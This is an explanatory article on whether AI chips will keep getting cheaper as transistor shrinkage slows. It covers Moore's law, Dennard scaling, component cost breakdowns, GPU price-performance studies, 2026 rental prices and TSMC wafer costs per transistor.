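# Whether AI hardware will keep getting cheaper once transistors stop shrinking

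## The question and how the cost of computing is made up

AI hardware is the equipment used to train and run AI models: processor chips, their memory, and the data centres that house, power and cool them. Computing of every kind has become cheaper for about sixty years, mainly because manufacturers kept making transistors smaller, fitting more of them onto the same area of silicon. Since the 2000s, each further reduction in size has taken longer and cost more. Whether AI hardware will keep getting cheaper depends on what else can lower the cost of computing. The candidates are larger investment, chip designs better suited to AI, better algorithms, automated chip design and automated production.

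### Chips and how factories make them

A transistor is an electrical switch. A voltage on one terminal, the gate, turns a current between two other terminals on or off. A chip factory, or fab, builds billions of these switches on a wafer, a silicon disc now usually 300 millimetres across, by projecting patterns of light onto it and etching layer after layer. It then cuts the wafer into dies, each a single chip. Some dies fail because of defects, and the share that works is called the yield. In one cost model, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks what goes into AI systems, assumes a $17,000 wafer, dies of about 800 square millimetres and a yield of around 60%. The wafer has room for roughly 65 dies of that size, of which about 39 would work, so each working die costs about $440. At a yield of 40%, it would cost about $650.

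A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, with a name such as 28nm or N3. The names once referred to lengths but are now just labels. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* explains that on the "5 nm" node, neighbouring gates are 48 nanometres apart and neighbouring wires are 36 nanometres apart.

Most AI work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, which carry out many multiplications and additions at once. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one such step on numbers with fractional parts, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Precision is the number of bits that store each number. A multiplier for 8-bit numbers takes up much less silicon than one for 32-bit numbers, so designers who accept coarser rounding get more operations from the same chip area. The numbers are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips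 next to the processor in the same package.

### Three claims under one name

In September 2022, Jensen Huang, the head of the GPU designer Nvidia, declared Moore's law dead, while Pat Gelsinger, then the head of Intel, called it "alive and well" (The Chip Letter). The two remarks don't necessarily conflict, because people use "Moore's law" for separate claims about density, about cost, and about speed and energy. For decades these claims were all true, so people had little reason to distinguish them.

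Moore's law was originally about the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component. Moore (1965) observed in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* that adding components to a simple chip lowers the cost of each, because the same silicon and package hold more. Past a certain point, yield falls so far that the cost per component rises again. In 1965 that cost was lowest at about 50 components per chip. The number had been doubling every year, and Moore expected it to reach 65,000 within ten years. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, which is Moore's law in the strict sense.

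A falling cost per transistor is a different matter. Flamm (2018), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, writes it as an identity:

*cost per transistor = (processing cost ÷ area of working silicon) × silicon area per transistor*

Shrinking transistors changes the last factor. A new node traditionally cut the smallest dimension by 30%, which halved the area of a transistor, since 0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.5. If processing a square centimetre costs the same as before, the cost of a transistor also halves, a fall of 21% a year with a new node every three years and almost 30% with one every two. Processing costs stayed nearly level for long periods only because yields rose and the industry occasionally moved to larger wafers, which spread the cost of each step over more silicon. The last such move came around 2002. The next size, 450 millimetres, had not arrived when Flamm wrote, and he dates the end of new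 nodes every two years to 2014. Density can therefore keep doubling without lowering the cost per transistor if the price of a square centimetre of finished silicon doubles too.

The claim about speed and energy goes back to Robert Dennard of IBM, who worked out in 1974 what happens when engineers reduce a transistor's voltage in step with its dimensions. If both fall to 0.7 of their old values, the energy of one switching event, which is proportional to capacitance times the square of the voltage, falls to 0.7³, or about 0.34. Twice as many transistors fit on the same area, and each can switch about 1.4 times as fast. Power per unit of area therefore stays roughly constant, because 0.34 × 2 × 1.4 is about 1. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) notes that under this rule, known as Dennard scaling, every generation of chips could be twice as complex and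 also faster, with no increase in power or cost.

In practice, power per area rose thirtyfold even while voltages fell roughly in step with dimensions, according to *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005). This was chiefly because designers raised clock frequencies faster than transistors sped up. Leakage then stopped voltages from following dimensions. A transistor turns on at its threshold voltage, and a chip that runs on a lower supply voltage needs a lower threshold to stay fast. But a transistor that is off still passes a little current, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls, at a rate that depends on temperature and that shrinking the transistor cannot change. From the 130nm node onwards, in the early 2000s, supply voltages hardly fell.

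With the voltage fixed, the same calculation gives 0.7 × 2 × 1.4, so each generation would have doubled the heat from every square millimetre. Designers therefore stopped raising clock speeds, which have been flat since 2004 according to *How Hardware Affects AI Progress*, a 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk. They used the extra transistors for parallel work, because two units at half speed use less energy than one at full speed. This suited AI well because a neural network's arithmetic divides easily among thousands of units.

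### The cost of one operation

A buyer of computing pays for operations, and transistors are only part of what an operation costs:

*cost per operation = (processor die + memory + packaging + design cost per unit + seller's margin) ÷ operations over the chip's life + energy, cooling and building per operation*

An invented example with round numbers shows how the parts of the cost interact. Suppose a chip sells for $30,000, averages 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and works for 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years. It performs 10²³ operations in that time. The chip and its share of the server draw 1.8 kilowatts, or 50,000 kilowatt-hours over the chip's life. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, this electricity costs $4,000. Cooling adds $1,000, and the building, with its power supply and network, adds $5,000.

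Now suppose a new node doubles the number of transistors on a die of the same size and cost. The clock speed stays the same, and each operation uses a quarter less energy. The chip does twice the work, needs twice the memory to keep its circuits busy, and draws one and a half times the power.

| Term | Old chip, whole life | Old chip, per 10¹⁸ operations | New chip, whole life | New chip, per 10¹⁸ operations |
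|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor die | $1,000 | 1¢ | $1,000 | 0.5¢ |
| Memory | $3,000 | 3¢ | $6,000 | 3¢ |
| Packaging | $2,000 | 2¢ | $2,000 | 1¢ |
| Design cost per unit | $2,000 | 2¢ | $2,000 | 1¢ |
| Seller's margin | $22,000 | 22¢ | $22,000 | 11¢ |
| Energy | $4,000 | 4¢ | $6,000 | 3¢ |
| Cooling | $1,000 | 1¢ | $1,500 | 0.75¢ |
| Building | $5,000 | 5¢ | $7,500 | 3.75¢ |
| Total | $40,000 | 40¢ | $48,000 | 24¢ |

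The cost falls by 40%, but the die contributes only half a cent of the saving. Most of the saving comes from spreading packaging, design and margin over twice as many operations, though shrinkage doesn't lower any of these directly. The cost of memory stays the same. Shrinkage therefore matters even though the die costs little, but anything else that raises the number of operations per chip, such as lower precision, better circuits, less idle time or a longer working life, would spread these costs in the same way. The saving on margin also depends on the seller. If a firm charged in proportion to performance, it would keep its 22 cents, and the total would fall only to 35 cents. Under Dennard's rules, the same step would also have raised the clock speed by a factor of 1.4 at no extra power, and the total would have been about 16 cents.

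Real accelerators have similarly lopsided costs. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* attributes $2,900 of that GPU's cost to memory, $1,100 to packaging, about $1,000 to good parts lost when packaging fails, and $900 to the two processor dies. These are estimates from public reports and analysts' figures, and the packaging loss could be anywhere from $420 to $1,700. The chip sells for $30,000 to $40,000, and the difference has to cover research and design as well as profit. Across the chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, Epoch AI finds that memory rose from 52% of component cost in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while processor dies stayed near 13%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that all three major HBM suppliers have effectively sold out and projects that the shortage will last through 2027.

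Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, with servers making up 60% of the total cost of ownership. The underlying model spreads the capital over the equipment's life and gives a total of about $8.5 billion a year. On the model's own inputs, electricity accounts for about $0.6 billion of that, or 7%. The yearly cost depends far more on how long the equipment lasts. It is about $13 billion if chips last three years and $7 billion if they last seven. Owners retire working chips partly because newer ones are so much better, so if progress slowed they could keep the old ones longer, which would offset part of the loss from slower progress.

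### One-off gains and continuing rates

The seller in the example above could halve its margin and take 11 cents off the old chip's 40 cents, but if it repeated the cut every two years it would soon be selling at a loss. Such a cut raises price-performance (computing performance per inflation-adjusted dollar of purchase price) only once, whereas a continuing rate of improvement compounds. At 41% a year, price-performance grows about thirtyfold in a decade. A one-off fourfold gain spread over four years also looks like 41% a year while it lasts, so nobody could tell the two apart from those four years of prices alone.

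Annual doubling from 1959 to 1975 implied a 65,000-fold rise in the number of components on a chip. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Gordon Moore (1975) split that rise into its causes. Larger dies accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, which together make 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called cleverness, which meant removing wasted space between components. By 1975 little such space was left, and he allowed cleverness at most another factor of four. Dies would keep growing and lines would keep narrowing. The 640-fold rise from those two causes over sixteen years is a doubling every 1.7 years, close to the two years he then forecast.

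Transistor shrinkage was itself a series of one-off gains, so the distinction between one-off gains and steady improvement is less sharp than it looks. Each new process node improved chips once, and together the nodes produced steady improvement because another was always in preparation. A sequence of different improvements could in principle do the same.

### Slower price declines and total computing

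The amount of computing that the world adds each year is the money spent multiplied by the operations each dollar buys. If spending doubles every year and operations per dollar rise by half, the yearly addition triples. If operations per dollar stayed flat, the yearly addition would still double for as long as spending did. Recent growth has relied heavily on higher spending. Epoch AI's Venkat Somala estimates that performance per dollar of AI chips purchased has risen about 49% a year since 2023. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is more than a tripling each year. The comparison is rough because the second figure covers only the largest site, while the first covers chip purchases more broadly. If costs fell more slowly, growth would become more expensive, but it would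 stop only if spending were also limited.

### Two answers

Those who think other improvements can replace transistor shrinkage can point out that the processor die is a small part of the cost. Every other part can fall too, since competition can reduce margins and production experience can make memory and packaging cheaper. Lower precision and specialised circuits raise the number of operations per chip. Even when Moore's law got its name, finer lines contributed a factor of 32 and cleverness a factor of 100. Horowitz and colleagues, writing just as Dennard scaling failed, judged that reformulating a problem to need less computation can cut its energy use by orders of magnitude, more than any other method. AI now brings in enough money to fund research into all of these methods at once.

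The opposing view is that shrinkage was an unusual kind of progress, because one repeatable procedure made transistors denser, cheaper, faster and more energy-efficient together, for decades, on a schedule suppliers could plan around. The substitutes mostly reduce one part of the cost and then reach a limit. Precision cannot go below one bit, profit margins cannot stay below zero, and a chip already specialised for matrix arithmetic has little to gain from further specialisation. Whatever fails to improve also takes up a growing share of the cost. In the example, memory stayed at 3 cents while the total fell from 40 cents to 24. Asterisk reports that over twenty years the arithmetic speed of processors rose 90,000-fold, while the bandwidth of ordinary memory rose only 30-fold. On this view improvements will still come, but each further doubling will cost more than the last.

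Both sides can accept the cost identity and the history. They disagree about how many large one-off gains remain, and about whether engineers can find the next one at a price the industry will pay before the previous one is used up.

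## What buyers of AI chips have got for their money

To measure price-performance, analysts divide each chip's speed by its price and fit a straight line to the logarithms of the results over time. The slope gives the yearly growth rate. For GPUs since 2006, the published rates run from about 26% to 49% a year. At the lower rate, a dollar buys ten times as much computing after a decade, and at the higher rate, more than fifty times as much. The rates differ mostly because analysts made different choices about what to count.

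### Lists of products

Epoch AI collected data on 470 GPUs that Nvidia, AMD and Intel released between 2006 and 2021. The number of 32-bit operations per second that a dollar bought doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72), or grew by 33% a year. The doubling time was 2.95 years for each month's top GPUs and 2.07 years for 26 GPU models that researchers had used to train well-known machine-learning systems.

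Epoch AI's analysts doubted that last figure. Laboratories with growing budgets may have moved from mid-range GPUs to the best ones, so part of the improvement in the sample may have come from buyers choosing better chips. The interval was also wide, 1.54 to 3.13 years, and included the rate for all GPUs. The analysts settled on about 2.5 years as the underlying pace.

The list mixed gaming cards with data-centre hardware, and a card that hardly anyone bought counted as much as a best-seller. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, narrowed the sample to the chips that do most AI work, with 102 models from the Tesla C870 of 2007 to the B300 of 2025. Speed per dollar rose 40.8% a year for 16-bit operations and 31.3% for 32-bit.

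Launch prices rose 14.8% a year across all the data-centre chips, and 22.7% a year for the top performer of each year, which is a doubling every 3.4 years. The top performers' 16-bit speed grew faster, at 68.7% a year, so their speed per dollar rose about 38% a year.

Memory per dollar improved far more slowly than speed per dollar. On the top GPUs, a dollar bought 5.8% more memory capacity each year and 5.6% more memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor. Over the eighteen years, speed per dollar rose about 300-fold and bandwidth per dollar 2.7-fold. Programs that spend most of their time waiting for data have therefore benefited little from the rise in speed per dollar. Across all the data-centre models, memory per dollar grew somewhat faster, at 9.0% a year for capacity and 7.8% for bandwidth.

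The prices are the least reliable part of these data. Nvidia seldom publishes prices for its data-centre chips, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues found no reliable price for about a third of the chip models they studied and left those out of every per-dollar estimate.

### The average dollar

A sales-weighted average avoids the problem of unpopular products. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many of each of 24 chips buyers had bought, and at what price, and calculated

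*performance per dollar = total peak performance of the chips sold ÷ total money spent on them*

This is the source of the 49% annual growth in performance per dollar for recent chip purchases. The 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66%, and the doubling time is 1.7 years.

Performance per dollar grew unevenly. Until mid-2024 it rose only 6% a year, because most of the money went to one product line, Nvidia's H100 and its variant the H200, whose price barely moved. When Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, arrived, performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year. By the last quarter of 2025, the two main Blackwell products, the GB200 and GB300, accounted for 79% of spending.

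Epoch AI's figures for individual chips can be used to reconstruct the average performance per dollar. Relative to an H100 at its 2025 price, the average was 0.92 in the first quarter of 2023, 0.98 in the second quarter of 2024, 2.27 in the third quarter of 2025 and 2.33 in the fourth, when growth had nearly stopped again. Over the whole period, performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, or 40% a year. The fitted rate is higher because the average was nearly flat, rose steeply and then flattened again, and a straight line fitted to that pattern is steeper than one joining its first and last points.

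Part of the rise came from falling sales of Nvidia's H20 rather than from better chips. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to fit within American export limits, and it gave a third of an H100's performance per dollar. It accounted for about a tenth of spending in early 2025, but sales had dropped to nothing by the end of the year. Without the H20, the average for the first quarter of 2025 would have been 1.75 units instead of 1.60, and the rise over the rest of that year would have been 33% instead of 45%.

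### Why the rates differ

| Study and sample | Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit speed per dollar | 33% | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI, 26 GPUs used in machine learning | 32-bit speed per dollar | 40% | 2.1 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 32-bit speed per nominal dollar | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, same GPUs | 16-bit speed per nominal dollar | 41% | 2.0 years |
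| Del Sozzo and colleagues, top GPU of each year | Memory bandwidth per nominal dollar | 6% | 13 years |
| Epoch AI, average purchase, 2023–2025 | Speed times bits per 2025 dollar | 49% | 1.7 years |

The studies nearly agree on how fast speed per dollar has risen at 32-bit precision. The two broad samples give 33% and 31% a year, and a later Epoch AI study quoted by Del Sozzo and colleagues gives 30%. They also cite work by Baily and colleagues in which the price of a given speed falls about 24% a year, which equals a 32% rise in speed per dollar. The agreement is partly luck, because Del Sozzo and colleagues count Nvidia's tensor cores, the circuits that multiply small matrices in one step, and the other estimates mostly leave them out.

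The 16-bit rate is higher because it includes a large one-off gain. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues use the 32-bit speed for earlier models. The new circuits, and the tensor cores that followed in 2017, raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. A tenfold gain spread over eighteen years equals about 14% a year.

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) measures the same jump within single chips. On average, a GPU runs 16-bit matrix arithmetic about 8 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and 8-bit about 13 times as fast. 32-bit speed usually doubles every 2.3 years, so an eightfold gain takes about seven years. Buyers whose models tolerated 16 bits got that gain by changing the number format on hardware that supported it. A record of what buyers got has to include the gain because it saved them money, but projecting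 the 41% forward assumes that gains of that size will keep arriving.

Correcting for inflation makes a smaller difference. It raises the growth rate, because older chips cost more when priced in today's money. Epoch AI's growth rate is 49% with the correction and 45% in nominal dollars. Del Sozzo and colleagues use nominal dollars, and with inflation at 2.5% a year their 41% would be about 44%.

All these studies use peak speeds from specification sheets. Training runs achieve between 20% and 70% of the peak, according to Epoch AI, depending on the model and on how engineers divide it among chips. Better software can therefore double what a buyer gets from the same hardware, and none of the series would show it. But on Nvidia's top GPUs the ratio of 16-bit speed to memory bandwidth has grown 30% a year, so a program that kept an old chip busy may leave a new one idle much of the time. Peak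 figures also assume a clock speed that a GPU can hold only briefly before it overheats.

The last difference is between the best chip on sale and the average purchase. At the end of 2024, a GB200 gave 1.72 units of performance per dollar, but the average across all purchases was 1.29 because half the money still went on the older H100 and H200. The average could then rise by a third without any new product, as buyers switched to the GB200. Over a long period, the best chip and the average purchase should improve at similar rates, but three years is short enough for this switching to matter a great deal.

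### Counting bits

Epoch AI's sales-weighted series uses a measure called Total Processing Performance (TPP), which comes from American export rules:

*TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number*

Multiplying speed by bit length is meant to make chips comparable across precisions. An H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 1,980 trillion 8-bit ones, and its TPP is 15,840 either way. A chip that doubles its speed only by halving the length of its numbers therefore does not raise its TPP. The 49% figure understates the gain for a buyer who moved from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic during those years, because that buyer also got twice as many operations from each unit of TPP.

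TPP stops being neutral between formats when a chip handles one of them unusually well, as the B300, the newest Nvidia chip in these data, does. Del Sozzo and colleagues give its speed as 4,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 14,000 trillion at 4 bits. That is more than a threefold increase, whereas the speed of other Nvidia chips would double. The B300's TPP is therefore 36,000 at 8 bits and 56,000 at 4 bits.

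Epoch AI describes the GB300, which belongs to the same generation as the B300, as roughly 200 times as powerful as Nvidia's P100 of 2016. Epoch AI seems to have used the 4-bit figure for the GB300. The P100 ran about 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a TPP of 304, and 200 times that TPP is about 61,000. The 8-bit figure would have made the GB300 only 118 times as powerful.

The choice of rating matters because the GB300 took more than half of all spending in the last quarter of the series. It gives 2.33 units of performance per dollar at its 4-bit rating, but would give about 1.5 at its 8-bit rating, less than the 1.76 of the GB200 it followed. Using the 8-bit rating for the GB300 would lower that quarter's average from 2.3 units to 1.9, and growth between the first quarter and the last from 40% a year to 30%. So about one-fourth of the measured growth rate depends on buyers being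 able to use 4-bit numbers. Many can when they run finished models, but training often needs higher precision to keep a model accurate.

### The seller's share

Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). In Epoch AI's figures, one of them, the TPU v6e, gives 5.88 units of performance per dollar, two and a half times as much as Nvidia's GB300. But Epoch AI prices the two chips differently. For Nvidia's chips, it uses what outside customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit. Google did not sell the TPU v6e during this period, so Epoch AI uses what Google pays to have it made, which is the production cost plus a smaller margin for the manufacturing partner. It treats Amazon's Trainium chips the same way.

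Nvidia's GB200 is built on the B200, a GPU that sells for $30,000 or more but costs about $6,400 to make. At that production cost, the GB200 would give at least eight units per dollar. This comparison slightly favours Nvidia, because the TPU's cost includes a partner's margin and the $6,400 doesn't. Even so, most or all of the TPU's lead in the table comes from Nvidia's profit margin. Google gets the cheap computing, but a customer who rents a TPU from Google also pays Google's margin, which the series leaves out.

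Performance per dollar can rise a lot without any technical progress. The H100 is a small example. Its price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, according to Epoch AI. After adjusting for inflation, buyers got 25% more performance per dollar from the same chip.

Competition could do much more. If rivals forced Nvidia to sell the B200 at twice its production cost, buyers would get between 2.3 and 3.1 times as much for their money, equal to two or three years of growth at 49%. Buyers could also get more for their money by switching suppliers. In the last quarter of 2025, the TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 took about 5% of spending. If they had taken half, at the same costs, the average dollar would have bought nearly 60% more. If that shift took three years, it would add 17% a year to the measured rate during those years only.

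A seller with little competition can also make a chip more cheaply and keep the saving as margin, leaving the purchase price unchanged. Some of the 22.7% yearly rise in the launch prices of Nvidia's top GPUs paid for more silicon and memory, and some of it increased Nvidia's margin. Launch prices alone cannot show how much went to each.

### Prices in 2026

Epoch AI ended its series with 2025 because sales estimates for later quarters were incomplete. Most purchase prices are still negotiated privately and not disclosed. The public quotes come largely from China, where export rules restrict supply. In September 2026, *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, from the Shanghai price-reporting firm SMM, recorded an H100 server on offer at 3.4 million yuan, or about $510,000. SMM warned that one quote could not represent the market. Eight H100s, the usual number in a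 server, would have cost $208,000 at Epoch AI's price for 2025, though a server also contains other parts. SMM's *H200 Cluster Demand Emerges, Whole-machine Warranty Premium* reported that prices for complete servers had risen three months in a row. These quotes suggest scarcity in one restricted market, and there are too few of them to extend the purchase-price trend.

Rents are easier to observe. Silicon Data (2025) compiles indices of hourly rates from many providers and adjusts them for location, cluster size and the connections between chips. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) reports that between January and August 2026 Silicon Data's rate for an H100 rose from just under $2 an hour to nearly $3, and its rate for a B200 from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80.

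Data from a second firm, Ornn Data, show a steeper rise for the newer chips. By October, rents had risen 160% since January for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, made the figures public. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reports that H100 and B200 rents had dropped about 23% below their January level in the first quarter, before demand picked up in the spring.

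Reported rents depend heavily on who is measuring. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) reports that on 1 October Nebius, which rents out GPUs, raised its list price from $3.85 to $4.50 for an H100 and from $7.15 to $8.50 for a B200. By 28 November the B200 was at $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). These figures do not form one series, but all the sources that track rents over the year show them moving in the same direction.

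For renters, the trend of 2023 to 2025 did not hold. A chip's peak speed is fixed, so a customer whose B200 rent rose 120% got 55% less computing per dollar, undoing about two years of growth at 49% a year. Moving to a newer chip did not fully make up for higher rents. A B200 has about 2.5 times the TPP of an H100, but on Silicon Data's figures it also rented for about 2.5 times as much in January, so it offered renters no more peak speed for their money. By August it rented for less than twice as much. Still, a customer who switched from H100s to B200s between January and August went from paying just under $2 to about $2.25 an hour for an H100's worth of performance.

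Rents this high reflect a shortage and are a poor guide to what chips cost to make. At $9.52 an hour, a B200 rented all year would bring in about $83,000, more than twice its purchase price. Some of that pays for the rest of the server, the building and the electricity, but much of it is a premium customers pay because chips are scarce.

Such a premium can shrink quickly. In late November the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that SpaceX, by then a large seller of computing, had cut its short-term rates for small clusters of Blackwell GPUs from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) reports that analysts at New Street Research saw no collapse in prices and thought the cut brought small customers' rates closer to what large ones already paid. SpaceX was also offering H200s for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, about 23% below that week's going rate,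 according to 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%*. If the shortage ends, rents may fall steeply for a year or two, and the fall may be mistaken for rapid technical progress.

Purchase prices might still have followed the old trend in 2026, but no published series yet shows whether they did. Someone who bought a Blackwell GPU at an unchanged price lost nothing when rental prices rose, and could have profited by renting it out.

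### From a past rate to a forecast

The 36–66% interval around Epoch AI's estimate covers only the uncertainty in fitting a line to twelve quarters, so it is not a range for future growth. Those quarters contain one full change of product generation, so the series cannot show how often such changes come or whether they are getting smaller. Even if the interval did hold for ten years, its ends would give a 22-fold and a 160-fold improvement, a range too wide to be of much use for planning.

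A longer comparison gives some evidence that the recent rate is not just an accident of a short window. Epoch AI estimates that the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was in 2016. Over nine years, that also comes to 49% a year, or about 42% at the 8-bit rating. But those years include the introduction of tensor cores, which was a one-time gain.

Many different causes could produce the same trend. Growth of 40% a year, for example, could come from smaller transistors with a steady profit margin, from better circuit design with no change in transistor size, or from technical progress faster than 40% with the seller keeping part of the gain. Each implies different future growth, and we cannot identify the cause from prices alone, just as Moore could not have known from component counts alone in 1975 that annual doubling was about to slow.

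## What it costs to make a transistor

Chip makers rarely publish what a transistor costs them. The available figures come from conference slides, investor presentations, analysts' models and reported wafer prices, and many were produced by people with something to sell. Most show the cost per transistor falling 20–30% a year until around the 28nm node, which entered mass production in about 2012. After that, some show a slow fall, others no change, and the newest a rise.

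### The case that costs stopped falling at 28nm

Or-Bach (2014) argued that engineers would keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip after 28nm, but without making each one cheaper, because wafers were becoming more expensive and large parts of a chip had almost stopped shrinking. One such part is SRAM, the memory on the processor die, which usually stores each bit in six transistors. It took up more than 65% of the average die, and input, output and analogue circuits took up at least another 10%. By the 16/14nm node, logic gates, which do the computing, could in principle become four times as dense, while fast SRAM would become only about 1.1 times as dense.

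A die might be 65% SRAM, 10% circuits that don't shrink and 25% logic. On Or-Bach's figures, the same design at 16/14nm takes up 75% of the original die area, made up of 59% for SRAM, 10% for the fixed circuits and 6% for logic. A wafer then holds a third more chips, so each chip costs more if the wafer's cost rises by more than a third.

Or-Bach runs MonolithIC 3D, a firm that develops ways to stack circuits in layers, and his article ended by recommending that approach. In 2023 he gained support from Milind Shah, Google's head of chip packaging according to TechSpot's *Google manager claims Moore's Law has been dead for 10 years*. At IEDM, a conference on transistor engineering, Shah showed the cost of 100 million gates at each node relative to 28nm. Each generation used to cut that cost by about 30%. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* describes the cost after 28nm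 as flat or even rising.

Shah counted gates, so he was making a stronger claim than Or-Bach, that even the circuits that still shrink had stopped getting cheaper. But Or-Bach publicized the chart as proof of his own forecast, and the published accounts don't give the wafer prices, yields or volumes behind it. Shah had interests too, since Google buys wafers and packaging matters more to chip designers when shrinking transistors brings less benefit than expected.

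Other companies' behaviour is harder to explain as salesmanship. According to Flamm, Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20nm node and stayed on 28nm for five years, a very long time in graphics chips. In 2015, Samsung was trying to sell 14nm wafers from its foundry business, which makes chips that other firms design. Its director of foundry marketing still said that a transistor cost more at 14nm than before and that the increase would continue.

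### Prices, costs and Intel's two histories

Flamm's study is the most independent of the early sources. He is an academic economist with public and charitable funding, though he had once advised an American chip-industry consortium. He used price indexes, which track what buyers pay for chips of comparable quality. South Korea's export price for DRAM, the ordinary memory in computers, fell 38% a year from 2005 to 2011, then rose 2% a year until 2016. Prices of Intel's desktop processors, adjusted for features such as speed and power use, fell 73% a year around 2000 but only 3% a year between 2010 and 2014.

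Prices can stop falling because costs stop falling or because sellers keep more of the savings as profit. Intel began a campaign to raise its profit margins in about 2010, when its rival AMD was weak, and by 2011 three firms sold at least 80% of the world's DRAM. The price indexes therefore probably overstate how much the decline in costs slowed.

Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, whose work Flamm disputes, doubted that the fall in prices had slowed even for processors. They argued that Intel had stopped cutting list prices on ageing chips and gave customers private discounts instead. Counting only newly released chips, they found that prices fell about 40% a year through to 2012. Flamm reasoned that such discounts would have made shop prices diverge from list prices after 2006. He compared the two for 163 processors and found no change in how they moved together. This weakens the objection but doesn't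 refute it, because large computer makers buy on private contracts that shop prices may not reflect.

Intel also gave investors conflicting figures for cost per transistor. A 2012 slide showed a transistor at the 22nm node costing about a ninth as much as one at 90nm, while a 2015 slide showed it costing about a quarter as much. In the 2012 version, costs fell about 30% a year until 2007 and 18% a year afterwards. The 2015 version showed slower falls in those years, then faster ones of about 20% a year at 14nm and 10nm. Flamm suspects that Intel had switched from using the density of transistors on real chips to using a theoretical density that ignores the extra room wiring needs.

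Still, costs don't stop falling in either version, and Flamm suggests that Intel's huge production runs are the reason. Each chip design needs its own set of masks, the plates that carry the patterns for every layer. At 14nm, a set cost an estimated $10–18 million. Spread across 5,000 wafers, that adds $2,000–3,600 to each wafer, but across 100,000 wafers it adds only $100–180. Some of the charts that showed costs rising below 28nm probably included masks and design work, which aren't part of a foundry's own processing costs. Unlike a start-up with its first chip, the maker of a best-selling AI chip can spread the cost of masks much as Intel did.

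### Dividing wafer prices by density

Reported wafer prices allow a rough check on these claims for TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes most advanced AI chips. TSMC does not comment on prices, and large customers pay less than small ones, so every wafer price here is a press or analyst estimate. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* lists $18,000–20,000 for an N3 wafer and $30,000 for one on its successor, N2. TSMC itself states that N2P, the version it expects most customers to use, fits 1.15 times as much on a chip as N3E, the mainstream version of N3. The calculation is then

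*change in cost per transistor = ($30,000 ÷ $20,000) ÷ 1.15 = 1.30*

A transistor on N2 would cost 30% more. This estimate uses TSMC's figure for chip density, which assumes a die with 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analogue circuits, according to AnandTech's *TSMC*. For logic alone, TSMC states a density gain of 1.2 times, which lowers the cost increase to 25%.

The previous step, from N5 to N3E, looks better. An N5 wafer cost about $16,000, and TSMC says N3E is 1.3 times as dense as N5 for a mixed chip and 1.6 times as dense for logic. At $20,000 for an N3 wafer, the cost per transistor falls by 4% for the mixed chip and 22% for logic.

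| Node change | Reported wafer price | Density gain stated by TSMC, mixed chip | Change in cost per transistor, mixed chip | Change, logic only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 to N3E | $16,000 to $20,000 | 1.3 | −4% | −22% |
| N3E to N2P | $20,000 to $30,000 | 1.15 | +30% | +25% |
| N3E to N2P, rival price estimate | $25,000–27,000 to $30,000 | 1.15 | −3% to +4% | −7% to 0% |
| N2P to A16 | $30,000 to $45,000 | up to 1.10 | +36% or more | not stated |

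TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) gives the rival estimate, citing a report that N3 wafers by then sold for $25,000–27,000. The two estimates agree on the price of N2 wafers but differ on N3, and both N3 prices may be right for different years. If so, N2 transistors cost much more than N3 transistors did when N3 was new, but about the same as N3 transistors did in late 2025.

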